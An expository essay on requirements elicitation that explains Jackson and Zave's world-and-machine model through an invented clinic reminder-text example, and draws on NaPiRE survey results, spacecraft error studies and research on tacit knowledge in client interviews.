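# Requirements elicitation and the gap between what clients ask for and what they need

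## What a requirement is, and how it can differ from a need

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve. In *Requirements Engineering*, an overview of the field, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook measure a system's success chiefly by how well it meets its intended purpose, and describe requirements engineering as the process of discovering that purpose. Clients usually arrive with a request already in words, but a system can match it in every detail and still leave their problem unsolved.

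The client is the person or organisation that commissions the system. The users work with it, and in a large organisation they may never meet the client. The analyst finds out what the system should do, and the developers build it, though on a small project one person may do both jobs. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, including clients, users and developers. The employees whose wages a payroll program calculates are stakeholders in it even if they never log in.

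Elicitation is the work of finding out requirements from people, documents and observed practice. Zowghi and Coulin (2005), in *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of techniques, report that the field has no standard definition of it. They describe it as learning and understanding the needs of users and sponsors, then as uncovering the wants of stakeholders. Needs and wants can differ. A need is the change in the client's world that would solve their problem, even if no one has put it into words. A stated requirement is what the client says or writes.

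### The world and the machine

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist who worked with him through the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues, such as who controls an event and what it means to refine a requirement.

People call many things requirements, such as that a computer weigh no more than a quarter of a kilogram, that the programs be written in Ada, or that the project finish by a certain date. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) limits the term to conditions on what happens in the world once the system is running. Jackson uses "machine" for what the developers build and "environment" for the part of the world it interacts with. For a lift controller, the environment includes the floors, shaft, motor, doors,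 buttons and passengers. A requirement (R) is a condition on the environment that the client wants the machine to make true, and it can be stated without mentioning a computer. For example, the lift must come to a floor when someone there presses the button.

The difficulty is that the computer has no direct contact with most of what R describes. It shares only a few events and states with the environment: it can switch the motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read sensors in the shaft. The car's position and speed are outside its reach. What connects them to the motor and the sensors is the way lifts work, and Jackson writes this down as a set of statements (E) that hold whatever the machine does:

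- With the motor on and its direction set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The "up" sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

A specification (S) describes the machine's behaviour at its boundary with the world, precisely enough for developers to build from. For a trip upwards, the machine sets the direction to "up", switches the motor on, waits until the sensor at the wanted floor comes on, and switches the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and the car then coasts 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below level. S does not mention the car's position, so it relies on E for the car to reach the floor. If the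 brake wore until the car coasted 14 inches, the same program would leave passengers with a step of almost six inches.

Jackson borrows two terms from grammar for the difference between R and E. R is in the optative mood, the mood of wishes, and E is in the indicative, the mood of fact. The analyst's work is sound when

E, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ reads "entails": R follows from E and S together. Jackson insists that the analyst be able to deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact about the world on which the argument leans therefore has to appear in E, where somebody can check it. Jackson calls the statements in E assertions and treats them as known. "Environment assumptions" is a more cautious name, since people are sometimes wrong about them. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's contribution, separates natural laws, such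 as those that govern a falling weight, from assumptions that may stop holding. Among the assumptions he singles out expectations about how people will behave, because no machine can enforce them.

### Three ways to miss the need

Even if the developers build S without error, the client's problem can remain unsolved because the stated R is not what the client needs, E is false, or R does not follow from E and S.

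In an invented example, a clinic has 200 appointments a week, each with a different patient, and 30 of the slots go unused. The practice manager, who is the client, asks a software firm for "a text to every patient the day before". The receptionists who keep the diary will be the users, and the patients are stakeholders. The clinic needs fewer unused slots. In turning that need into a request, the manager has assumed that patients miss appointments because they forget and that the phone numbers on file are current. If both assumptions are true and the specification is sound, 200 patients get a text, the 30 who would have forgotten turn up, and no slot goes unused.

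In the first case, patients have other reasons for staying away. Of the 30, only 10 forgot. Another 12 knew they could not come but gave up on cancelling when the clinic's phone line was busy, and 8 had recovered and did not call. The program works, all 200 texts arrive, and the 10 who would have forgotten come, but 20 slots stay empty. R holds for every patient, yet two thirds of the problem remains. A text that let patients cancel by reply, with a waiting list from which the receptionists could fill the gaps, might have dealt with much of the rest, but nobody had asked for one.

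Van Lamsweerde's handbrake controller goes wrong in the same way. The controller is required to release the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens because the driver has pressed the accelerator to set off. But starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the controller would meet its requirement and release the brake even if the driver did not want to move.

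The formula E, S ⊢ R does not guard against this, because it includes nothing beyond R. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary drawn from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, defines a requirement as a property intended to express the customer's desires, and a customer can desire the wrong thing. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler's 2023 slides for a Waterloo course, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, add a goal G above R and require R to entail G. In the clinic, G is fewer unused slots, and the step from R to G depends on the manager's belief about forgetting. Breaking goals down into subgoals is a separate technique, but adding even this one goal exposes the belief as an assumption that could be false.

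Now suppose the manager is right about forgetting, so all 30 absent patients forgot, but wrong about the phone numbers. Forty of the 200 are out of date, and 12 of those belong to forgetful patients. The program sends a text to each of the 200 numbers on file, as S prescribes, but only 160 patients get one, and 12 slots go unused. This time R itself fails, even though the code has no errors.

A well-known case of a false E comes from aviation, and van Lamsweerde identifies it as the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day. As Godfrey and colleagues describe it, the requirement was that the pilot could engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The software could not sense this directly, so it allowed reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels were sending pulses. This relied on two assumptions, that the sensors send pulses exactly when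 the wheels turn and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The requirement follows logically from the software's rule and these assumptions, but the second assumption was false on the wet runway. The wheels skimmed over the water without turning, the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft overshot. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the incident might have resulted from the wrong assumption.

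Jackson traces a similar error at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where in 1979 a panel light showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit rule for what "the valve is shut" meant, and recommends that analysts write such a rule for every basic term they use. The clinic would benefit from such rules too. If a patient cancels an hour beforehand and nobody takes the slot, the slot is unused, but a receptionist may not count it as a missed appointment.

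E can also start out true and become false, possibly because of the new system. Jackson's E describes the world after the machine is in place, and human habits in that world are hard to predict. Once the clinic's patients get used to the texts, some may stop writing appointments down, and an out-of-date phone number will then do more harm than before. *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 1997) quotes a 1994 keynote in which Jackson said two things are known about requirements, that they will change and that they will be misunderstood.

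For the last case, suppose that all 30 absent patients are forgetful, that all 200 numbers are current, and that under S the program sends a text at nine each morning to every patient whom the diary lists for the following day. The receptionists take bookings until six in the evening. In a typical week 25 patients book after nine for the next day, and the program never texts them. R therefore does not follow from E and S, and an analyst who tried to write out the derivation would get stuck on these late bookings. The loss is small, because people rarely forget an appointment they made the day before. Suppose that one of the 25 does.

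Godfrey and colleagues list the possible repairs when the derivation fails: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions about the world, or weaken the requirement. The firm could have the program immediately text anyone who books after nine for the next day. The clinic could stop taking next-day bookings at nine, which would make a stronger E true. Or the manager could decide that late bookers do not need a text. Adding "nobody books after nine" to E without changing the clinic's practice would also complete the derivation on paper, but the assumption would be false and would hide the gap.

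The first of these repairs doesn't work for some requirements. Jackson imagines a client who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the sensors don't detect which passenger pressed which button. Meeting the requirement would mean changing the lift itself.

| Clinic, one week | Program meets S | Patients who get a text | Slots still unused (30 before) |
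|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as the manager believes, S sound | yes | 200 | 0 |
| Most absent patients had not forgotten | yes | 200 | 20 |
| 40 phone numbers out of date | yes | 160 | 12 |
| No text for late bookings | yes | 175 | 1 |

The figures are made up, but the pattern can easily occur. A manager who checked the system only against her request would reject the version that misses 25 patients but loses one slot, and accept the version that reaches everyone but leaves 20 slots empty.

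### What the developers can and cannot see

The developers pass every time because the specification divides the work. Jackson described it in 1997 as a bridge, with analysts on one side reasoning about the world and programmers on the other able to judge their software without mentioning the environment or the client's requirement. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had gone further in 1989 and called the specification a "firewall" between two problems. The correctness problem is whether the program meets the specification, and Dijkstra thought symbol manipulation was the right tool for it. The pleasantness problem is whether anyone would want a program that meets it, which he left to psychology and experiment.

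Jackson later came to think that the wall does not hold. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he argues that even a programmer asked to print the first thousand primes has to know what a prime is, and that for systems which act on the physical world, a specification cleanly separating software from surroundings is "simply impossible". He also judges that most software failures stem from something other than programming errors in the narrow sense, though this is his considered opinion, not a count. His objection applies to the clinic, where a programmer who had worked at a reception desk would probably have asked about late bookings, while one who saw only S would have had no reason to.

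Despite this criticism, the formula is still useful as a checklist. Godfrey and colleagues call it a guideline, because E and R both describe a world that never behaves quite as any model of it does. They separate proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence. An analyst can discover at a desk that late bookers get no text, but has to try the phone numbers to find out whether they are current. The machine can help a little, since a failed delivery is an event that it shares with the world, but a text to a number that now belongs to a stranger would look like a success. The system has no record of a patient's reason for staying at home. Similarly, in Jackson's lift example, the controller has no record of a passenger who gives up waiting in the lobby and walks away, and an analyst would learn of the problem only by standing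 in the lobby or by asking.

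## Where a need is lost between client and specification

The clinic's manager believed that patients missed appointments because they forgot, so she asked for reminder texts. A need can be lost in the client's own explanation of the problem, as it was here, or at any later stage. The client may leave it out of the request, the analyst may misunderstand it, the author of the specification may omit it or describe it vaguely, and it may change while the developers are still building. The evidence on the early stages comes mostly from psychology and practitioners' opinions, while the evidence on the later ones also includes project records.

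### The client's own explanation

A client who asks for a system has usually already settled on an explanation of the problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) examined how well people can explain even their own behaviour. They reviewed experiments in which psychologists had influenced people by known means and also asked about their feelings or motives. This let Nisbett and Wilson compare the known cause with what people reported.

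In one of these experiments, by Valins and Ray, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they took to be their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when the word "SHOCK" appeared, just before an electric shock, and stayed level for pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought them irrelevant. They had apparently inferred from the heartbeat that snakes did not frighten them so much. But when the experimenters asked how afraid of snakes they were, their answers did not reflect this. In most of the studies in the review, people's behaviour likewise changed, but their descriptions of themselves did not differ significantly from those of a comparison group.

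People answer "why" questions fluently, but Nisbett and Wilson argue that they may be reporting whichever cause seems plausible rather than remembering how they reached a decision. Their answers are right when the true cause is noticeable and is one people would expect to have that effect. Otherwise they tend to be wrong.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they thought were hidden, and that some of the supporting experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found that participants had some access to their reasons. The experiments also differ from software projects, where a client often has to explain what other people do, though this is hardly easier than explaining one's own behavior. A clinic manager may believe that patients miss appointments because they forget, which is plausible. If she never rings her own clinic,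 she may not think of the busy phone line. She could check her belief against a log of unanswered calls. Asking the patients would help less than she might expect, because some who gave up on the phone line might also say they forgot.

### The request

The manager may also want things that she does not mention. Some of these implicit requirements seem too obvious to state, and others rest on tacit knowledge, which she uses without putting it into words. The NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering) surveys provide evidence on how much trouble such omissions cause. Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner, two researchers in Germany, started the series in 2012 because the field had little data on practice.

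Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report on the second round, which ran in 2014 and 2015. The team invited one person to answer for each company, or for each autonomous unit of a large one. Of the 354 organisations that agreed to take part, 228 in 10 countries finished the questionnaire, 74 of them in Brazil and 41 in Germany. Respondents rated 21 problems that the team had drawn from earlier studies and picked the five most critical in their own projects. They then described the causes and effects of those five in their own words, and marked any that they considered a major cause of project failure. Ten problems led the list:

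| Problem | Respondents who put it in their worst five | Of these, tied it to project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract, open to several readings | 76 | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 | 24 (33%) |
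| Poor communication within the team | 62 | 25 (40%) |
| Stakeholders who have trouble separating requirements from solutions they know | 56 | 10 (18%) |
| Too little support from the customer | 45 | 24 (53%) |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| Weak access to customer needs or business information | 42 | 16 (38%) |

The other eleven problems were terminology, unclear responsibilities, weak support from the project lead, missing traceability (links from a requirement to its source and to the code that meets it), gold plating (features nobody required), weak knowledge of the customer's field, a weak relationship with the customer, technically unfeasible requirements, vague requirements for qualities such as speed or security, frequent changes in the customer's business, and tension between a very novel product and the need for formal acceptance.

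Nearly half the respondents listed incomplete or hidden requirements among their five worst problems. The problem also ranked in the top three in every group when the researchers sorted companies by size and by whether they planned projects in advance or used agile methods, which break projects into short cycles. It includes both clients leaving something out and analysts failing to ask. Respondents gave 91 causes, and the most common were weak qualifications and lack of experience in the requirements team, at about 9% each. Stakeholders without a clear view of the business and poor elicitation techniques each accounted for about 4%.

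The clinic's manager asked for a text message when she needed fewer unused slots, which fits the table's row on stakeholders and known solutions. A quarter of respondents recognised this problem, but fewer than one in five of those tied it to project failure, the lowest share in the table. The problem may do little harm, or its harm may be hard for developers to see, since a project that delivers what the client asked for can look like a success.

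### Between client and analyst

Even a complete request can go wrong if the person who hears it knows little about the client's work. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed people on 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988). According to C2 Wiki's notes on the study, most of the systems were military, and they usually took hundreds of people half a decade or more. The researchers traced how three problems affected productivity and quality through the way people think, deal with each other and organise their work. The problems were thinly spread knowledge of the field in which the system would operate, fluctuating and conflicting requirements, and communication that got stuck or broke down.

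These problems make one another worse. When few people understand the client's field, the others depend on them to explain it, and they can become a bottleneck. Curtis and colleagues found that designers needed scenarios of the system in use to understand how it should behave, but that customers too rarely passed them on. In the clinic, a scenario in which a receptionist takes a call at five o'clock for the next morning would have exposed the gap over late bookings. Their interviews on 17 projects can show how such a breakdown happens, but not how common it is on smaller or commercial projects.

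More NaPiRE respondents linked project failure to poor communication with the customer than to any other problem. Some in large companies said that sales teams and product managers stood in for the end user, so developers heard about the need second-hand. Respondents at small companies using agile methods, which depend on frequent contact with the customer, complained that customers skipped meetings or had no time to explain what they needed. Among the 78 causes that respondents gave for poor communication, the most frequent category, at about 12%, was "inherent communication flaws", which only restates the problem. Missing direct contact (10%) and language barriers (9%) are more useful to an analyst.

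### On paper

Once requirements are written down, errors leave records. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) examined the safety-related software errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the work process that had made the mistake likely.

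Lutz found that about half the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that were present but did the wrong thing. In other cases the developers had left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or had set a wrong value for a condition or limit. The main human mistake behind all of these was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement. Lutz also found faults in how the software interacted with other components. These came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the developers and other groups, often the systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team.

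Many of the flaws that Lutz describes concern the environment assumptions, E. Nobody had documented how the hardware behaved, or nobody had passed the document on, so the programmers worked from false beliefs about the world outside the software. She concluded that safety-related errors tend to start in inadequate requirements, whereas other errors more often start in the design.

Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, separated requirements that nobody had thought of from requirements that somebody had misunderstood. They read 463 anomaly reports from testing the two Mars Exploration Rover spacecraft and nearly 200 critical ones from seven spacecraft already in flight. Engineers file such a report whenever a system does something they did not expect, even if the software is working correctly.

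| What the report revealed | Testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement, met by changing the software | 46 | 11 |
| New requirement, met by changing a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, documentation improved | 5 | 1 |
| Misunderstood requirement, nothing changed although the confusion could recur | 26 | 4 |

New requirements outnumber misunderstandings in both columns, but misunderstandings are far from rare. In one misunderstanding, a tester thought that a data channel reported a counter's current value, when it reported the highest value the counter had reached. The software was correct and the design had a sound reason, but the tester's reading was a natural one. Lutz and Mikulski treat such reports as warnings that the same behaviour may later surprise an operator. The new requirements found in testing came mostly from subtle dependencies among software components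 or between software and hardware, which engineers would have had trouble foreseeing. Lutz and Mikulski therefore reject the idea that a good process can find every requirement at the start.

Records like these are better evidence than memory, because engineers wrote them about particular errors at the time. Even so, Lutz had to judge which human mistake lay behind each fault. The records also leave out almost all cases in which the request itself was mistaken, because engineers report software that surprises them, and a system that meets a mistaken request may not surprise anyone in testing. Accident investigators can also miss the origin of an error. Leveson, an MIT engineer, compared reports on spacecraft accidents and found that in several cases investigators blamed the software but never examined how its developers had produced it.

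### Changed needs and conflicting ones

When a client asks for something different halfway through a project, the developers see a new request, but at least three different things may have happened.

The client may have misstated the need from the start. The clinic's manager already needed a way to fill cancelled slots when she asked for reminders, and better questions could have brought it out then. Or the need may have changed. If the clinic switches to same-day appointments while the firm is writing the program, a reminder sent the day before becomes useless, and no initial interview would have revealed this unless the manager already knew of the plan. Or stakeholders may disagree. The manager may want patients to cancel by text to free the phone line, while the receptionists want them to call so that they can offer another date. Each has described the need accurately. The analyst can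 find the conflict, but someone with authority over the clinic has to settle it.

Research on practice often lumps together needs that change and needs that stay the same but are discovered late. Curtis and colleagues treat fluctuating and conflicting requirements as a single problem. The NaPiRE category of moving targets is broader still. Of the 61 causes respondents gave for it, about 15% were changing business needs and 10% volatile industries, which are real changes. Another 13% were customers who did not know what they wanted, and their needs may have stayed the same while they worked them out. One respondent blamed confusion and turnover among senior managers. Another complained of stakeholders who joined late and came up with new things, though these stakeholders may have had the same needs all along without being asked about them.

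Méndez Fernández and colleagues found that moving targets, or needs that change during a project, were among the five worst problems for companies of every size that planned their projects in advance. Among agile companies, this problem ranked that high only in large ones, where 17 of 39 named it. They take this as support for the premise that agile development helps teams adapt to changing needs, and suggest that large companies may run longer projects, in which more can change. But some groups were tiny, such as the four medium-sized companies that planned in advance. Agile teams may also be less inclined to call a change a problem, since their method allows for it.

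An analyst also cannot always sort the cases out afterwards by asking the client. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered correctly. A client who has changed her mind may therefore sincerely say that she wanted this from the beginning. A dated note of what she said and why would be better evidence than her memory or the analyst's.

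Some new requirements arise even though the client needs and wants the same things as before. On one of the spacecraft in Lutz and Mikulski's study, a damaged solar array could not deploy correctly, and engineers sent up new software to compensate. The mission's needs had not changed since launch, but an assumption about the software's environment had become false, so the specification had to change.

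### How far opinions can show causes

Across all the problems, 177 of the 228 NaPiRE respondents named at least one cause, and the research team sorted their answers into 92 kinds. Respondents most often named lack of time (42 respondents), followed by lack of experience in the requirements team (41), weak qualifications in that team (31), poor communication with the customer (30) and requirements that stayed too abstract (29). Twenty said that the customer did not know what he wanted. The respondents work on development projects, yet two of the three causes they named most often are shortcomings of the requirements team.

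Méndez Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that a survey can only reveal perceptions. Nisbett and Wilson's argument explains why this is a particular weakness for questions about causes. Lack of time is a plausible cause of almost any failure, so respondents might name it whether or not their project was short of time. Some answers are also circular, since poor communication with the customer appears both as a problem and as a cause of problems.

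Of the 76 respondents who put moving targets among their worst problems, 39 tied them to project failure, but the team did not ask how many of those companies' successful projects had moving targets too. If nearly every project has moving targets, most failed projects will have them, whatever caused the failure. Estimating their effect on failure would require comparing projects that differ in this respect but are otherwise similar.

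Repeating the survey does not remove these doubts. Incomplete or hidden requirements were also by far the leading problem in the first round, which covered 58 companies, and the Brazilian answers in the second round produced the same leading problems as the full set. The opinion is therefore widespread and stable, but a mistaken theory shared by practitioners would be just as stable. Agreement between different kinds of evidence counts for more. Lutz studied error records from an industry that few NaPiRE respondents came from, and also found missing requirements and poor communication between groups behind many faults. This makes it more credible that omissions often cause trouble, but not that inexperience or haste causes the omissions.

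Méndez Fernández and colleagues planned to redesign the questionnaire for a third round, due to start in 2017. They wanted more objective questions about what teams do, which would give researchers something to compare with respondents' opinions. They also wanted to ask a series of "why" questions about each problem instead of asking for a single cause. These would draw out each respondent's theory in more detail, but would not establish whether it was true of the project.

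## What clients know but do not say

NaPiRE respondents who complained of hidden requirements did not have to explain why they were hidden. A client may have refused to mention something or never noticed it, and a question that works with one client may be useless with another.

In 2002 US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Knowns and Unknowns*, by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, credits Gervasi and other requirements researchers with adding a fourth kind, the unknown known. This is something the client knows but the analyst doesn't know to ask about. A known unknown is easier to deal with. For example, if a civil servant wants software to monitor EU projects, the analyst can assume some monitoring already happens and ask how it works.

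Clients may not mention something they know because they choose not to, do not see that it matters, cannot put it into words, or do not realise that they know it.

Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, retell a possible case of deliberate silence. Two consultants at a large American university kept struggling to promote schemes to help students. They came to believe that the administration cared most about looking after the faculty but could not say so, because this conflicted with the official mission statement. This was only a theory, and an analyst who gets nowhere with a client should be slow to assume that the client is hiding something. If the consultants were right, rewording the question would not have helped. A group meeting might have made things worse, since Goguen and Linde warn that people may not feel free to voice unpopular views in front of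 others of different status. Comparing the mission statement with the university's spending would have worked better, because nobody would have had to admit anything.

A client who doesn't realise that a fact is important will usually mention it if a question happens to touch on it. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, describe an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, but had not thought this relevant. The analyst made the false environment assumption that they were digital, and asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff. The historian asked if it mattered, and then said that there was no digital archive.

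Analysts can also rely less on luck to make such discoveries. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018), in *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, suggest card sorting, in which an expert sorts cards, each naming a concept from the field, several times by different criteria. For software meant to detect early dementia from how people use a computer, a neuroscientist might sort "memory", "attention" and "language" by how strongly a decline indicates dementia, and then by how easy each is to assess. Sutcliffe and colleagues think this can also bring out knowledge that experts withhold on purpose. That seems less likely, because an expert who wants to hide something can arrange the cards to do so.

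Clients also know things they cannot explain when asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Goguen and Linde give the example of tying shoelaces. Almost any adult can do it, but people explain it very badly when researchers ask them to, because they learned by watching and have never had to tell anyone how. Sailors may do much better, since they have words for knots. An analyst who cannot get an explanation can watch the work instead. According to Sutcliffe and colleagues, skilled observers notice when an expert's actions reveal something unspoken, and ask about it.

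Finally, clients may not realise that they know something. Suppose that the clinic's receptionists always keep two slots a day free for emergencies. They all take "the next free appointment" to exclude these slots, and nobody mentions this until a new colleague offers one to a caller. Faßold, in a magazine for requirements engineers, traces an explanation of such cases to Berry, who concluded that a 1979 project had succeeded precisely because of a lack of knowledge of the client's field. Experts do not notice unstated assumptions, and an outsider asks the questions that expose them. Berry added that no two people make exactly the same assumptions, so experts can disagree without knowing it; two receptionists might, for example, be keeping different slots free.

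This conclusion comes from a single project and seems to conflict with Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe's finding that thinly spread knowledge of the client's field damaged large projects. Sutcliffe and colleagues report that most studies find some knowledge of the field helps analysts. Both could be right, since ignorance may prompt a good question, but understanding the answer takes some knowledge.

In *Identifying Tacit Knowledge-Based Requirements*, Sawyer and Stone (2006) describe requirements that have no clear source but that stakeholders insist are necessary. They think these probably rest on tacit knowledge, and they built a tool that traces a requirement back to the elicitation records. If the tool finds nothing, the analyst has a reason to go back and ask stakeholders why they insist on the requirement.

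### Saying and doing

The shoelaces are an example of what social scientists call the say-do problem. Anthropologists have long known that people's accounts of how they weave a basket, choose a chief or write a program are unreliable. Goguen and Linde treat describing an activity as a separate skill from doing it. People become good at descriptions they often have to give, and there is no reason to expect them to be good at others, though they may still answer when an analyst asks. Goguen and Linde therefore advise analysts not to ask people to describe activities they do not normally describe, or else not to believe the answers.

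Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were about people's reasons for what they do, while this argument is about the steps they follow, so a client could be wrong about both.

The setting of a question also affects the answer. Goguen and Linde cite research in which an adult experimenter, usually white, showed Black American children a toy and asked them to describe it. The children gave short, hesitant replies, and some researchers concluded that they lacked language. The linguist William Labov brought a rabbit into a classroom, told the children that it was shy and needed someone to talk to it, and left the room with the teacher while a tape recorder ran. The children spoke fluently and in far more complex language. In the original test, a child might well have wondered why an adult who could see the toy wanted to hear about it. A receptionist might wonder the same when an analyst asks her to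 explain a diary that is open in front of them both.

Goguen and Linde's examples come largely from outside software, and they acknowledge that the research behind their approach had not yet been done in requirements engineering. Their advice does not rule out interviews. A receptionist who trains new staff has probably explained the diary many times, so an analyst can reasonably ask her about it. Goguen and Linde also accept that open-ended interviews may be adequate when the analyst needs only the broad structure of an activity.

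### Why leaving things out usually works

The clinic's manager asked for "a text to every patient the day before". She did not say that she meant the day before the appointment, that only patients with an appointment should get one, or that the texts should not arrive at three in the morning. Leaving these details out saves effort on both sides, provided the listener fills the gaps as the speaker would. People fill such gaps so easily that they rarely notice. Ferrari and colleagues point out that when people hear that a friend went to the bank to open an account, nobody thinks of a river bank.

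Leaving things unsaid becomes a risk when the listener has a different background. One of Ferrari's clients wanted software that would tell people which bin to use for packaging. He remarked that people would not be fined for failing to recycle something the town had not marked as recyclable. This puzzled the analyst, who lived where nobody was fined for recycling badly. In the client's town, the bins stood inside apartment blocks and the authorities did fine the residents. A neighbour would have understood the remark without this explanation. Speakers cannot easily tell which facts they can safely leave out, because all of them feel equally obvious.

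Ferrari and colleagues take over a set of distinctions from Gervasi's group that show where the knowledge gets stuck. A piece of knowledge is *relevant* if it matters to the project. It is *accessible* to a person who can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding, and *expressible* if that person could put it into words. It is *articulated* once the person has done so. They then define a piece of knowledge k* as tacit when

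relevant(k*) ∧ accessible to client(k*) ∧ ¬expressible by client(k*) ∧ articulated by client(k) ∧ ¬accessible to analyst(k*)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The client can use k* but cannot express it properly or in full, and instead says something related, k, from which the analyst cannot recover it. When the art historian said that he attributed paintings by "connoisseurship", the word was k. The procedure behind it, which compares a painting with the style and themes of an artist's earlier work, was k*.

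The distinctions separate a client's failure to express something from an analyst's failure to grasp what was expressed, but they leave out motive. The art historian with his paper archive could have expressed what he knew but did not, and the same was true of the university administrators if the consultants were right. By the formula, their knowledge was not tacit. Elsewhere, Ferrari and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anything a client knows but does not pass on, whatever the reason. This looser sense is often more useful to an analyst, because the fact will be missing from the specification whether or not the client could have expressed it.

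### Ambiguity as a sign

The word "connoisseurship" confused the analyst, so he asked about the method. Ferrari and colleagues believe that confusion often prompts such questions. They simulated 34 interviews in which clients described software they wanted, with Ferrari as the analyst each time. The clients were 11 experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and public administration, and 7 software engineers. Ferrari noted whatever seemed ambiguous to him, and the team extracted 232 ambiguous remarks from the notes and recordings. A remark counted as ambiguous if the analyst understood it differently from the client, found no acceptable meaning for it, or could not choose between several meanings.

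In one interview, a client wanted to know how long he would wait for a bus and where the bus was. Ferrari understood the request but not why the client needed the location, since the waiting time seemed to be enough. The client explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic so that he could go another way. He needed help choosing how to travel, and a waiting time would have given him only part of that.

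The team then judged what kind of knowledge had come out of each ambiguity:

| What came out | Interviews with software engineers | Interviews with experts in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken knowledge of the requirements | 59% | 15% |
| Unspoken knowledge of the client's field | 12% | 61% |
| Unspoken knowledge of the goals | 4% | 8% |
| Something the client had not known either | 16% | 12% |
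| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

At least nine in ten cases of ambiguity led to unspoken knowledge. This is weaker evidence that ambiguity is a good guide than it seems, because the analyst marked only remarks he did not fully understand, and asking about such a remark nearly always produces something new to him. The team did not measure how much unspoken knowledge came out in other ways. They also ran the interviews, sorted the remarks and devised the categories themselves, and they warn readers against treating the figures as a test of their idea.

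The 232 include misunderstandings that the analyst missed at first only where a later remark revealed them. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change", and Ferrari took this to mean the speed of the rocking. He realised his mistake only when she described a sequence of movements in different directions. Without that detail, he would have left the interview with a clear but wrong requirement. Analysts can look for such errors by repeating back what they have understood, which Ferrari and colleagues found useful.

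In other cases, the client does not know what is needed either. A physician wanted software to help general practitioners identify skin diseases, and agreed that its goal was to prevent unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Later he complained of doctors who prescribed the wrong drug, which is a different problem. When Ferrari pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and then said that the main objective was to help doctors recognise a potentially severe condition. He may have worked out his goal during that pause. Goguen and Linde hold that clients know their organisation's needs but have no ready-made model of the system, and that requirements emerge when clients talk to people who know what is technically possible.

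### Following the ship surveyors

Even skilled interviews depend on what clients say. Sporsem and colleagues compared what people say with what they do at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. DNV was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and report faults. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and had some of them try out the new software online every two or three months. The researchers interviewed four developers, two managers and three surveyors. They also spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers with them.

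Researchers saw that surveyors judge a ship's condition from clues such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew. Minutes after boarding one ship, a surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive atmospheres, and then found many other faults. He said the decision came from gut feeling, which took years of experience to learn.

Surveyors also depend on the goodwill of the captain and crew, who open hatches and stop maintenance work for them. They build this goodwill over coffee, then plan the day with the captain using drawings and checklists, printed or on the surveyor's screen. The developers did not know their software played a part in these conversations, because the surveyors considered them informal and of no interest to developers.

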